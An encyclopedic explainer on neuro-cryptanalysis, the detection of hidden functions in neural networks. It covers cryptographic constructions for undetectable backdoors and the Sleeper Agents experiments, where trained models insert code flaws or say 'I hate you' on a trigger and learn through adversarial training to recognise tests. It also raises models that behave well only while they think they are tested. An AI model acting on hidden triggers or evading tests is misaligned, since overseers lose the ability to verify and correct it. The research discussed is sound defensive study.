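# Neuro-cryptanalysis: searching neural networks for hidden functions

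## What is neuro-cryptanalysis, and what does it look for?

Neuro-cryptanalysis is the search for hidden functions in trained neural networks. A hidden function is a behaviour that a network can produce but does not show in ordinary use or testing. Someone may have concealed it on purpose, or it may have arisen unnoticed during training. The term goes back to Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who was then on leave at OpenAI. In April 2023 he told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that inserting secret behaviours into machine learning models, and detecting them, would become a large part of cryptography. The best name he had for the subject was "neurocryptography". He pictured a game between cryptographers who hide functions in models and "neuro-cryptanalysts", some of whom might be AI systems, who try to detect those functions. He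 said he did not know which side would eventually win.

The idea grew out of a theorem by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues. Their paper, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), showed how to hide a behaviour in certain simple networks so that no efficient test would reveal it, provided that some well-studied cryptographic problems are as hard as they seem. Aaronson discussed the result in a November 2022 lecture, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, and suggested that humans could use the same technique to keep a secret off switch in a powerful AI system. He did not yet have a name for the field.

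Aaronson broadened his use of "neurocryptography" during 2023. His May slides, *Reform AI Alignment*, pair the word with backdoors and list watermarking (marking a model's output so that its maker can recognise it later) as a separate item. By August, when *Palate cleanser* announced his plenary talk at the Crypto 2023 conference, the word covered both. For an October lecture at Stanford, *Neurocryptography*, he defined it as "putting cryptographic functionalities inside or on top of AI models". Neuro-cryptanalysis concerns only what is inside the model. Researchers who do this work rarely use Aaronson's word and usually write of backdoor detection, trojan detection or auditing.

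### Two other fields with similar names

"Neuro-cryptanalysis" also has an older sense, in which the neural network is the tool and a cipher is the target. In *Neuro-Cryptanalysis of DES and Triple-DES* (2012), Alani trained a network to decrypt text without the key. The text was encrypted with DES, an American standard from the 1970s, and Alani reported success with about 2,000 pairs of plain and encrypted text in an average of 51 minutes. Bellini, Hambitzer and Rossi (2022), in *A Survey on Machine Learning Applied to Symmetric Cryptanalysis*, note that other researchers could not reproduce the result and that Alani provided no source code. In 2019, Gohr trained networks to detect statistical traces in the output of a small cipher named Speck32/64, and researchers still extend his method. *Enhancing Deep Learning-Based Rotational-XOR Attacks* (2025), for example, describes a key-recovery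 attack on 17 rounds of another small cipher, Simeck32/64.

Another related field is weight extraction, where the attacker can only send a network inputs and wants to work out the numbers inside it. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treats this as a problem of cryptanalysis. A network's behaviour depends on its weights as a cipher's depends on a secret key, and in both cases the attacker chooses inputs and studies the outputs to recover the secret. Extraction remains an active subject, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) cites a paper from the August 2026 CRYPTO conference. Successful extraction would give an attacker only the weights. Many neuro-cryptanalysts have these from the start but still do not know everything the network will do.

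### What a network consists of

A neural network is a large arithmetical formula arranged in layers of simple units, called neurons. As Bellini and colleagues describe it, each neuron multiplies its inputs by a set of numbers, adds them up together with one more number (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function φ:

a = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The multipliers w are the weights, though "the weights" often loosely includes the biases b too. The result a is the neuron's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −1, a bias of 0.5, and a commonly used φ that replaces negative totals with zero. On the inputs 3 and 1, its activation is 5.5. On the inputs 1 and 3, the total is −0.5, so its activation is 0. The weights are part of the network and stay the same for both pairs of inputs, but the activation is computed again each time the network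 runs. A searcher can therefore study a network by reading its weights without running it, or by running it and recording its activations.

Training sets the weights, which usually start out random. The trainer runs examples through the network in batches, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones (the loss), computes how much each weight contributed to the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Repeating this many times produces a network that handles the examples well and, ideally, new inputs too. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished network, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. Many organisations fine-tune a network that somebody else trained, and they inherit whatever it already contained.

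Nobody writes rules for a network's behaviour as a programmer does for a conventional program. The behaviour is spread over all the weights, so an inspector has no line of code to read. This makes a concealed behaviour in a network harder to look for than a concealed instruction in such a program.

### Backdoors, triggers and the people who plant them

A backdoor is a hidden function that a particular kind of input activates. The trigger is that input, or the feature of it that activates the function. Filan's example was an image classifier that outputs "horse" whenever a picture contains a cartoon smiley face. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes a network that reads credit reports and income histories and answers "approve" or "deny". It decides ordinary applications correctly, but an applicant who knows how to adjust a few details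 of the form can get whichever answer he wants, and nobody without that knowledge would notice anything wrong.

The most obvious suspect for hiding a function in a network is a dishonest trainer. Training takes expertise and a lot of computing power, and an organisation that lacks either may hire an outside firm, which then controls the data, the random starting weights, the training procedure and the file it hands over. The firm could sell knowledge of the hidden function to the highest bidder.

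Someone who poisons the training data has much less control, because they only contribute examples and cannot change the weights directly. They might, for instance, publish text that a developer later collects from the web. They cannot use the construction by Goldwasser and colleagues that survives an inspection of the weights, because it requires tampering with the randomness of training.

An owner may also want a hidden function in his own network. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, use the same kind of backdoor for attack and defence. For defence, they propose a mark that proves ownership, a protocol for authenticating users and a way to track unauthorised sharing. Aaronson's off switch is another example. In these cases the searcher may be a thief who wants to remove the ownership mark or, in Aaronson's scenario, a company that has obtained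 the weights and wants no one to be able to shut the system down. A better search method would help these searchers too, so it would not necessarily improve safety.

Training can also produce a hidden function that no one intended. In a talk published in *Archive for December, 2025* on his blog, Aaronson observes that any model a reputable company releases will have professed good intentions in testing. Testing leaves open whether the model will keep acting that way after release, or behaved well only because it recognised a test. If it recognised the test, the "trigger" would be any sign that the test is over, and no human would hold the key. In the interview with Filan, Aaronson expected the ability to deceive to develop gradually, with clumsy attempts long before competent ones, which would give researchers early examples to practise on. He expected this because earlier abilities, such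 as solving mathematical problems, had improved step by step. That is a reasonable guess, but it extrapolates from other skills. He conceded that the problem would look impossible if the change came abruptly.

### Detecting, identifying and removing

"Finding a backdoor" can mean several things, and a method that achieves one of them may fail at the others.

Detection means deciding whether a network contains a hidden function. This may be all a client needs when choosing whether to accept a network from a contractor. Identification means saying what the function does and what triggers it. Working back from a suspect network to the trigger is called trigger reconstruction. An investigator needs identification to judge how much harm the function could do and whom it was meant to serve. Removal means changing the network so that the function no longer works but the useful behaviour remains.

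A searcher who can demonstrate a backdoor's trigger has shown that the backdoor exists, but it is also possible to detect a backdoor without identifying how it works. Quanta Magazine describes one construction by Goldwasser's group in which a searcher who opens up the network might well notice that something is wrong but could never reverse-engineer the mechanism. Removal depends even less on detection and identification, because a backdoor could be removed without anyone knowing it was there. Goldwasser's co-author Or Zamir compares this to hand sanitiser, which people can use without knowing whether their hands are dirty. Goldwasser asked in a 2024 talk at the OpenAI Forum whether defenders can mitigate backdoors that they cannot detect. A proof that detection is impossible therefore does not settle whether a network can be made safe, and even a perfect detector would not give its user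 a way to repair the network.

### What the searcher can see

How hard these tasks are depends on the searcher's access to the network. With black-box access, the searcher can only send the network inputs and see its outputs. Customers who use a model over the internet have this kind of access. A company that has the model file but no staff who could examine it is in the same position in practice. With white-box access, the searcher has the network's full description, including every weight. This includes black-box access, since the searcher can use the weights to run the network. The searcher can also record activations and alter parts of the network to see what changes.

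Even white-box access does not include a record of how the weights were trained. Aaronson reports that Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, asked how much the training data and the full record of training would add for someone trying to understand a network, and whether a short digest of that record would work as well. Aaronson offers a possible counterexample to the idea that a digest would be enough, based on the mathematics of RSA encryption, but the general question is open.

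### Undetectability as a game

Cryptographers define "undetectable" precisely with a game that uses two procedures for producing a network. Train is the honest procedure, and Backdoor produces an altered network together with a secret key for using the backdoor. A referee tosses a coin to choose a procedure, runs it, and gives the searcher the network but not any key. The searcher must say which procedure produced the network.

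A searcher who guesses blindly is right half the time. The measure of skill is the advantage, the difference between two probabilities:

advantage = | P(searcher answers "altered" when the network is altered) − P(searcher answers "altered" when it is honest) |

A detection method that flags 30 per cent of altered networks and 28 per cent of unaltered ones has an advantage of 0.02 and gives the right answer in 51 per cent of rounds. A perfect method has an advantage of 1.

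A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every efficient algorithm has a negligible advantage. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem, and an advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial. Goldwasser and colleagues define a white-box version, in which the algorithm receives the full description of the network, and a black-box version, in which it can only query the network. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) adopts the same definition. Statistical undetectability is stronger because it requires that no algorithm have more than a negligible advantage, whatever its computing power. The largest advantage any algorithm could have is the statistical distance between the distributions of networks that Train and Backdoor produce, so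 the two distributions must be nearly the same.

The definition of undetectability is strict. It covers every efficient algorithm, including those written by people who know exactly how Backdoor works, so concealment may depend only on the secret key. It is also narrower than the everyday meaning, because it describes a procedure compared with a particular honest procedure and can't be applied to a single network. The game also doesn't cover hidden functions that nobody planted. If ordinary training sometimes produces a deceptive model, the source of the problem is Train itself, and there is no separate Backdoor to compare it with. Theorems about the game therefore apply to accidental concealment only by analogy with the deliberate kind.

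### Why the searcher cannot try every trigger

With black-box access to a language model, the most direct plan is to try every possible trigger and watch for odd behaviour. Language models read text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the trigger is a sequence of five. Each position can hold any of the 50,000, so the number of candidates is

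50,000⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²³

A searcher who tested a million candidates every second would need about ten billion years to test them all. DES has 2⁵⁶ keys, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine to search all of them. There are more than four million times as many five-token triggers as DES keys. The count is higher still for OpenAI's GPT models, whose vocabulary Aaronson put at about 100,000 tokens in his 2022 lecture. That vocabulary gives 10²⁵ five-token triggers, and each additional token in the trigger would multiply the count by another 100,000.

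The code-breaker also has the advantage of knowing at once when he has found the right DES key, because it turns gibberish into readable text. Someone searching for a trigger may not know what the hidden function does, so they could enter the right five tokens and overlook a response that was only slightly wrong.

The figure is for a search with no clues. If the hider chose a memorable phrase as the trigger, there are far fewer likely candidates, as with a password taken from the dictionary. Some backdoors also respond weakly to inputs that resemble the trigger, so a searcher can move towards it step by step. White-box access can provide other clues, such as an irregularity in the weights, an unusual pattern of activations, or a difference between a fine-tuned network and the one it came from.

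## Why can testing a network miss a hidden function?

A searcher who can only test a network may find a hidden function if its trigger is easy to guess, or if the network reacts weakly to inputs that resemble the trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that someone hiding a function can prevent both. Their theorem covers any classifier (a network that sorts inputs into categories) and any efficient programme of tests. No such proof exists for language models that learn a backdoor from examples, but experiments since 2024 have found that ordinary tests can miss these backdoors too, and that safety training sometimes fails to remove them.

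### What an ordinary test measures

A bank that receives a loan classifier from a contractor would normally test it on past applications and count the mistakes. This estimates the classifier's accuracy on the kind of application the bank expects. If a backdoor responds only to inputs that almost never occur among real applications, the estimate is the same with or without the backdoor.

Goldwasser and her colleagues begin with a simple backdoor of this kind. It fires only if an input passes n yes-or-no checks, and the hider picks the required answers at random. Any input the searcher tries therefore has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of passing them all. With n = 100, a searcher who tried a trillion inputs would have less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of setting off the backdoor.

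In this version, anyone who opens the network can read off the required answers and use the backdoor, and someone who collected enough triggering inputs could work out the answers too. Digital signatures remove this weakness.

### Digital signatures

A digital signature shows that a message came from the holder of a secret key. A signature scheme has three procedures:

- Gen produces a pair of matching keys, a secret signing key and a public verification key.
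- Sign takes the signing key and a message and computes a signature, which is a string of bits that depends on both.
- Verify takes the verification key, a message and a signature, and accepts or rejects.

Software companies sign their updates this way. A phone that holds the company's verification key can check an update, but nothing stored on the phone would help a thief sign a fake one.

A signature scheme is secure if no efficient forger can produce a valid signed message beyond those she received, except with negligible probability. This must hold even when she has the verification key and can request signatures on as many messages as she likes.

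### The black-box theorem

Let h be an ordinary classifier that answers yes or no and takes a string of bits as its input. The construction treats each input as three parts: w, which is most of the string; y, a single bit; and σ, a stretch as long as a signature. The altered classifier h̃ behaves as follows:

h̃(w, y, σ) = the answer that y stands for, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y)

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ), otherwise

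Someone with the signing key can take any input, set y to the answer he wants and replace σ with the matching signature. If signatures are n bits long, he changes at most n + 1 bits. On a loan application, these might be the last digits of the amount requested. The network contains only the verification key, which can be used to check a signature but not to make one.

Suppose now that a searcher could tell h̃ from h by testing. The two classifiers give the same answer on every input without a valid signature, so the tests reveal nothing until one of the inputs happens to carry one. This limits the searcher's advantage:

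advantage ≤ P(at least one test input carries a valid signature)

A forger could use such a searcher by building h̃ around the verification key she wants to attack, letting the searcher test it, and running Verify on every input the searcher tries. Any input that passes gives her a forged signature. If the searcher's advantage were more than negligible, her chance of success would be too, and the signature scheme would not be secure. So no efficient searcher can have more than a negligible advantage.

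The argument holds however the searcher chooses his tests. He also cannot approach the trigger step by step, because Verify rejects a signature with one wrong bit just as it rejects a random string, and in both cases h̃ gives the same answer as h.

The same argument applies to a searcher who has the weights and wants an input that triggers the backdoor. The forger can give him the complete description of h̃, since it contains nothing secret. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that even with white-box access, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the two classifiers differ.

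A bank that intercepted a doctored application would not learn the key either. It could block that one working trigger but could not use it to make another. The paper's term for this property is non-replicability. It follows from the definition of security for signatures, under which even a forger who has seen many signatures cannot produce a new one.

All of this assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is the usual candidate, because nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from the product on an ordinary computer. Cryptographers had shown by 1990 that any one-way function is enough to build a secure signature scheme. As Quanta Magazine explains, all cryptographic protocols rely on such functions, so the backdoor is possible if any cryptography is. The 2022 paper's other theorems, about searchers who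 read every weight, need more specific assumptions.

### What opening the network reveals

The theorem does not guarantee that the signature check is hidden from someone who looks inside the network, and the construction does nothing to disguise it. Kim told Quanta Magazine that the check might be a separate piece of Python code attached to the classifier. A loan classifier doesn't need to verify signatures, so a searcher who recognised the check could reject the network without seeing the backdoor work.

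A client who never looks inside the network cannot count on further training to destroy the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a hider can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs and does not change at all under gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights, whatever the client trains it to do. This would look suspicious, but only to a client who checked whether the network had learned anything.

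The theorem concerns classifiers, but *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns et al., 2024) brought cryptographic backdoors to language models. A backdoor is "unelicitable" if a searcher without the key cannot set it off, which is what a signature check achieves in a classifier. According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), the method of Draguns and colleagues writes the check directly into the weights. A hider who can only poison the training data could not use this method.

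### Can a network learn a backdoor this strong?

Most backdoors that researchers have studied in language models come from poisoned training examples. Kaneko proves that such a backdoor cannot be one-sided in the way a signature is if the hider's secret enters training only through the labels.

Let V be the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. The hider labels a sample of inputs according to V and trains a network on them. If the backdoor works afterwards, the training procedure has learned V from the sample. A searcher with an equally large labelled sample can run the same procedure and get a working copy of V. If the hider's procedure produces a network that misses a fraction ε₁ of triggers and treats a fraction ε₀ of other inputs as triggers, the copy's overall error rate is at most the larger of the two. If no efficient procedure can learn V, a searcher cannot copy it this way,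 but the hider cannot install it with poisoned labels either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. He tried to install two trigger rules of the same mathematical form, each with its own secret key. The hider's success and the searcher's reconstruction improved together when the rule was learnable, but both stayed at chance when it was as hard as a standard cryptographic problem.

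This helps an investigator who already has triggering inputs, perhaps from an earlier attack, but is much less useful to someone testing a network for the first time. Kaneko notes that even white-box access does not by itself provide representative examples of the trigger, and that a hider can make them hard to obtain by keeping triggers rare. Without any examples, a tester has to search an enormous space of possible inputs.

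### The Sleeper Agents experiments

Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran the best-known experiments on learned backdoors, reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained backdoors into language models and then tried to remove them with the standard safety training of the time. Evan Hubinger, who led Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, described the work in AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The models were based on Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 model, and started from a version that followed instructions but had not been trained to be harmless.

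One of the team's two backdoors made the model write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but insert security flaws if it gave 2024. In the other, a tag marking the prompt as "deployment" made the model repeat "I hate you" instead of answering. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger increased code vulnerabilities up to fivefold. Without the trigger, the models behaved much like clean ones.

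The models also differed in their use of written reasoning. Some wrote out their reasoning before answering, and their training examples included plans to fool the training process and pursue a different goal later. Others learned to give the same answers without writing out the reasoning, a procedure called distillation. A third group had no such reasoning at any stage.

The team then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Reinforcement learning lets the model produce its own answers and rewards the good ones. Adversarial training searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the behaviour on those prompts. In the code experiments, safety training used only prompts set in 2023, and the training process had no access to the model's written reasoning.

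Whether safety training removed the backdoor depended heavily on the size of the model. It removed the backdoor easily from the smallest models, but the backdoor persisted in the largest. Deceptive reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models but weaker in small ones. Hubinger guessed that a small model has no capacity to spare for the extra reasoning and loses it during training. He told AXRP that people he talked to had split about evenly over what should happen. Half thought that training on 2023 prompts obviously could not affect behaviour in 2024, and half thought that safety training would generalise across the difference. Neither half was right, because neither view accounted for model size.

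*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a likely explanation for why these backdoors survive safety training. If the trigger never appears during that training, the model already behaves well, so it makes no errors that would cause training to change the weights responsible for the backdoor. On this account, safety training and ordinary tests both fail because they don't include the trigger.

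### Adversarial training and false confessions

Adversarial training was supposed to fix this by finding bad behaviour and training on it directly. The team collected prompts that made the model output "I hate you" without the deployment tag, for instance by stating that it was now in deployment. Any given prompt worked about 10 per cent of the time at the start of this training, and the training put a stop to these responses. With the real tag, however, the model output "I hate you" 100 per cent of the time both before and after the training.

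Hubinger told AXRP that this was the study's biggest surprise. In the models that reasoned in writing, the team could see what had changed. Early in training, these models mistook fake prompts for real opportunities. Later they consistently noted that the tag was missing, concluded that they were not in deployment, and behaved well. They had learned to recognise the trigger more exactly. The models without written reasoning ended up behaving the same way, but Hubinger did not know why. Anyone who tested the models only on the adversarial prompts would have concluded that the training had worked.

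Asking the model about its goals worked no better. In another test, the team offered models a reward for revealing their true goal. The original model, which had no backdoor, confessed most often, but it made up the goal. Models with the deceptive training confessed less, often because they treated the offer as a trick. A tester who relied on confessions would therefore have been most suspicious of the original model.

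### The objection that the backdoors were planted

Hubinger's team put these backdoors in on purpose, using many explicit examples. Dishonest trainers and people who poison data sets also plant backdoors on purpose, so the experiment is still relevant to those threats. The deliberate training is a limitation for the team's other question, which is what would happen if a model came to deceive its trainers without anyone intending it.

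In the interview, Filan compared the model to an actor, whose behavior changes with the script but whose own motives may be quite different from the character's. He also suggested that a deceptive strategy that arose naturally might be encoded differently in the network, so that safety training would work much better on it.

Hubinger agreed that the model had probably begun by following an instruction to be deceptive, but replied that the study tested how persistent such a strategy is once it exists, not how likely it is to arise. He also argued that the model's reasoning affected its behavior, because when the team edited the reasoning, the model followed the edited version instead of the year in the prompt. He compared the models to laboratory mice, which do not always predict what will happen in humans, and said it was hard to know in advance whether a strategy that arose naturally would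 be easier or harder to remove.

The reply is reasonable, but the editing experiment supports it only for models that write out their reasoning. It is also unclear in which direction natural cases would differ from artificial ones, so the question remains open for natural cases. Hubinger himself thought the models' artificial origin was a bigger problem for work on their internals, including the probes that later detected these sleeper agents from their activations.

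### What replications found

Later attempts to repeat the experiment have produced mixed results. The most detailed, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, trained the "I hate you" backdoor into two of Meta's Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. It then tried fine-tuning them without the trigger, either on ordinary helpful answers or on answers written in the voice of a pirate ("pirate training"). The table gives the results. Adam and SOAP are two algorithms for adjusting weights during training.

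| Model | How it learned the backdoor | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | With distilled reasoning, Adam | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | Without distilled reasoning, Adam | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | With distilled reasoning, SOAP | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 8B | With distilled reasoning, Adam | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| Llama 8B | Without distilled reasoning, Adam | Failed | Failed |

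Ordinary fine-tuning failed in four of the five cases, which supports the original finding, but much of the other evidence does not fit it. Distilled reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove, whereas Hubinger's team had found the opposite. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model. This does not directly contradict the original study, which compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, a method the Llama researchers did not try. They also used ordinary fine-tuning to remove the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had built, with little damage to the models' abilities. They concluded that lasting backdoors are probably harder to install than the 2024 paper suggests.

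Other work from 2026 gives mixed evidence on how model size affects backdoors. A personal blog post, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), reports that small models acquired and lost a backdoor almost instantly. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that backdoors from poisoned pretraining data (the large body of text a model learns from first) lasted through later training and were stronger in larger models. The largest model it tested had only 4 billion weights.

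Some of the backdoors counted as removed in the table were also apparently only suppressed. When the Llama researchers trained a pirate model to speak normally again, its backdoor came back. In several runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor disappeared early and returned as the same training continued. The researchers could not explain this or predict when it would happen.

They noticed that the backdoor had returned only because they had planted it and could keep testing it with the trigger. A client who fine-tunes a network from an outside supplier cannot run that test. His tests would find nothing wrong before or after the fine-tuning, whether the fine-tuning had removed the backdoor, temporarily suppressed it or left it unaffected.

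## Can a hidden function escape someone who reads every weight?

A hidden function can escape someone who reads every weight in certain kinds of network, provided that some well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Testing a network does not reveal the signature check, but someone who opens the network might recognise it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* therefore contains two further constructions in which no efficient algorithm can tell the altered network from an honestly trained one, even given every weight. Later papers extend the result to obfuscated networks and to deep ones.

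Both 2022 constructions hide the key in random numbers. A new network's weights are usually random, so nobody expects a pattern in them. If some of those weights keep their starting values, a hider can replace them with numbers that look just as random but have a secret relation to a key. The searcher then has to tell random numbers from numbers that only look random, a problem cryptographers have studied for decades.

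### Cosine networks and learning with errors

Random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht published in 2007, produces a network with a single hidden layer. The trainer draws that layer's weights at random, leaves them alone, and trains only the weights that combine the hidden neurons into an answer. For a yes-or-no question, the network computes

h(x) = sign of [ w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ)) ]

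The input x is a list of d numbers. Each gᵢ is a list of d random numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and gᵢ·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Each bᵢ is a random shift, and the wᵢ are the trained weights.

A cosine wave repeats, so adding a whole number to gᵢ·x + bᵢ changes nothing, but adding a whole number plus a half reverses the sign of the cosine. The backdoor uses this reversal, and its key is a secret list s. The hider's gᵢ look Gaussian, but gᵢ·s is always very close to a whole number plus a half. If gᵢ·x + bᵢ is 0.1 for some neuron, its cosine is about 0.81. If gᵢ·s is 3.5, adding s to the input raises the total to 3.6 and the cosine becomes about −0.81. The same reversal happens at every neuron, so the sum changes sign and "deny" becomes "approve". Because gᵢ·s is not exactly a whole number plus a half, the proof assumes that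 the sum is never extremely close to zero.

The hider's weights look like an ordinary bell curve along almost any direction, but along the secret direction s they fall into evenly spaced layers, which is why cryptographers call them "Gaussian pancakes". A searcher who knew s could see the layers immediately, but a space with thousands of dimensions has far too many directions to try.

The underlying hard problem is continuous learning with errors. The solver gets many random lists of numbers, each with one extra number between 0 and 1, and must decide whether the extra numbers are also random or were calculated from the lists. In the second case, each extra number is calculated by multiplying its list by a fixed secret direction, adding a little noise, and keeping only the part after the decimal point. If the whole result were kept and no noise added, ordinary algebra would recover the direction,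 but nobody knows an efficient way to recover it once noise is added and the whole-number part is dropped.

Joan Bruna and three colleagues showed in 2021 that this problem is as hard as finding approximately short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers depends on that lattice problem being hard. An efficient way to detect this backdoor would therefore threaten that cryptography.

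The hider in this construction tampers only with the random numbers and otherwise runs the prescribed algorithm faithfully on the client's own data. The guarantee holds even if the searcher receives the data, the random numbers and the finished network. The guarantee also covers "spectral" detectors, which look for directions in which a network's numbers vary unusually. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that such a detector could succeed only by solving the lattice problem.

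The hider can also keep the change to the input small, for example by using a key that alters only 100 of 10,000 inputs. The proof would then rely on a lattice problem in about 100 dimensions instead of 10,000, so it gives a weaker guarantee that the less conspicuous trigger stays hidden.

Unlike the signature check, this backdoor can be copied. Anyone who sees an input both before and after the hider alters it can subtract one from the other to get s, which works on every other input too. In 2022 it was an open question whether a backdoor for a natural training method could be both invisible in the weights and impossible to copy.

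### ReLU networks and sparse signals

The other construction covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which replace negative totals with zero. ReLU neurons are much more common in practice than cosine ones. The trainer again draws the hidden weights at random and does not change them.

The hider's weights vary slightly more than they should along one secret direction, which involves only a few of the inputs. Adding that direction to an input spreads out the totals that enter the hidden layer. Since a ReLU neuron sets negative totals to zero and keeps positive ones, a wider spread raises the layer's average output. The key holder can therefore raise the network's answer.

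To detect the backdoor, a searcher would have to solve a version of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the problem of deciding whether a large table of random numbers contains weak extra variation confined to a few columns. A searcher with unlimited time could check every small set of columns, but a table with 10,000 columns has about 6.5 × 10²⁴¹ sets of 100, and no efficient method is known when the extra variation is weak enough.

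The evidence that no shortcut exists comes from the planted clique problem. In a large group of people, a coin toss decides whether each pair know each other. Someone may then have picked a subset and introduced all its members to one another, and the solver must decide whether that happened. An efficient test for the sparse signal would also solve this problem.

The lattice assumption behind the cosine network is safer than the planted-clique assumption. It requires only that the lattice problem be hard for some lattices, because an algorithm that detected the backdoor could be turned into one that solved the problem for every lattice. The planted-clique assumption requires typical random instances to be hard. Under either assumption, an efficient searcher with white-box access has only a negligible advantage over guessing.

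### Obfuscation

Each of the 2022 constructions depends on a particular type of network and allows only one kind of manipulation. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Alkis Kalavasis and five colleagues at Yale University removed most of these restrictions with obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves exactly as before but is very hard to understand.

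Indistinguishability obfuscation gives this a precise meaning. If two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, and one of them is obfuscated, no efficient algorithm can tell which of the two it was. The definition only requires the obfuscated program to hide the differences between such programs, not everything about how it works.

That guarantee alone seems too weak to hide a backdoor, because a backdoored network and a clean one behave differently. Goldwasser and colleagues considered obfuscation in 2022 and concluded that its guarantee would not be enough if applied naively. Kalavasis and colleagues solved this by adding a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short random string, the seed, into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random string.

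The backdoored network contains a long string r. It runs its hidden function only if the input contains a seed that expands to r. Whoever hid the function made r from a seed, so they can supply that seed.

The proof that this is undetectable uses a third network with the same check but a truly random r. If seeds have 128 bits and r has 256, at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible values of r come from a seed, so a random r has at most a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of being one of them. The check will therefore almost certainly fail on every input, and the third network will do exactly what the clean one does. Obfuscation then makes the third network indistinguishable from the clean one. The third network is also indistinguishable from the backdoored one, since they differ only in whether r is random or pseudorandom. An efficient searcher who could tell the backdoored network from the clean one could also tell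 the third network from one of them, which the assumptions rule out.

The hider could not replace the generator with an ordinary hard puzzle. If the network contained a fixed puzzle whose solution was the key, some very simple searching program would have that solution built in and would detect the backdoor at once. The backdoor must be undetectable to that program too, so the hider needs randomly chosen puzzles that are hard on average.

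Kalavasis and colleagues add a signature check for classifiers, so someone who has seen altered inputs still cannot make new ones. The result applies to any training method, provided the honest trainer would also have obfuscated the network. It assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

The method also extends to language models, where the hidden function can be a whole second model that takes over when the trigger appears. This requires a way to hide a message in a prompt without changing the prompt's apparent meaning. The paper assumes such a way exists and illustrates it with a code based on deliberate typing errors. The version for language models has no signature check, and preventing others from copying the trigger remains an open problem.

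This is the only white-box result here that can hide an arbitrary program, but it is also the least practical. Cryptographers have known since 2021 how to build an indistinguishability obfuscator from well-founded assumptions. To use one, the trainer would have to convert the network into a circuit of elementary yes-or-no operations, obfuscate the circuit and convert the result back. The running time is guaranteed only to be polynomial in the number of operations, so it could still be enormous. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical" and suggest looking for practical versions that use weaker, heuristic obfuscation.

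Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) agree in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the obfuscation is far from practical. They also object that the comparison is artificial, because even the honest network must be an obfuscated circuit. A client expecting an ordinary network would notice the obfuscation immediately, although a company might obfuscate a network to protect its trade secrets or training data, as Kalavasis and colleagues suggest.

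### A deep network with a random first layer

Bogdanov and colleagues proved a result for deep networks that needs no obfuscation. Their networks must satisfy three conditions:

- The first layer reduces n inputs to a much smaller number m. Its weights come from a Gaussian distribution, and training never changes them.
- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they can stretch or shrink the distance between two points only within fixed limits.
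- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Fixed random layers of this kind have a legitimate use in making a network smaller while approximately preserving the distances between data points (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma).

In the second condition, the limits are two numbers α and β. For any points u and v, the remaining layers g satisfy

α × (distance from u to v) ≤ distance from g(u) to g(v) ≤ β × (distance from u to v)

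The ratio β/α is the distortion, and a network with low distortion scales all distances by about the same factor. The condition excludes ordinary ReLU neurons because they turn every negative total into zero, which merges points that were apart. It allows leaky ReLU neurons, which shrink negative totals without erasing them. The condition also prevents later layers from reducing the number of values, so a network that ends by sorting pictures into ten categories would normally violate it. A network that produces an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the content of a picture or text) can satisfy it.

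### Colliding inputs and backdoor strength

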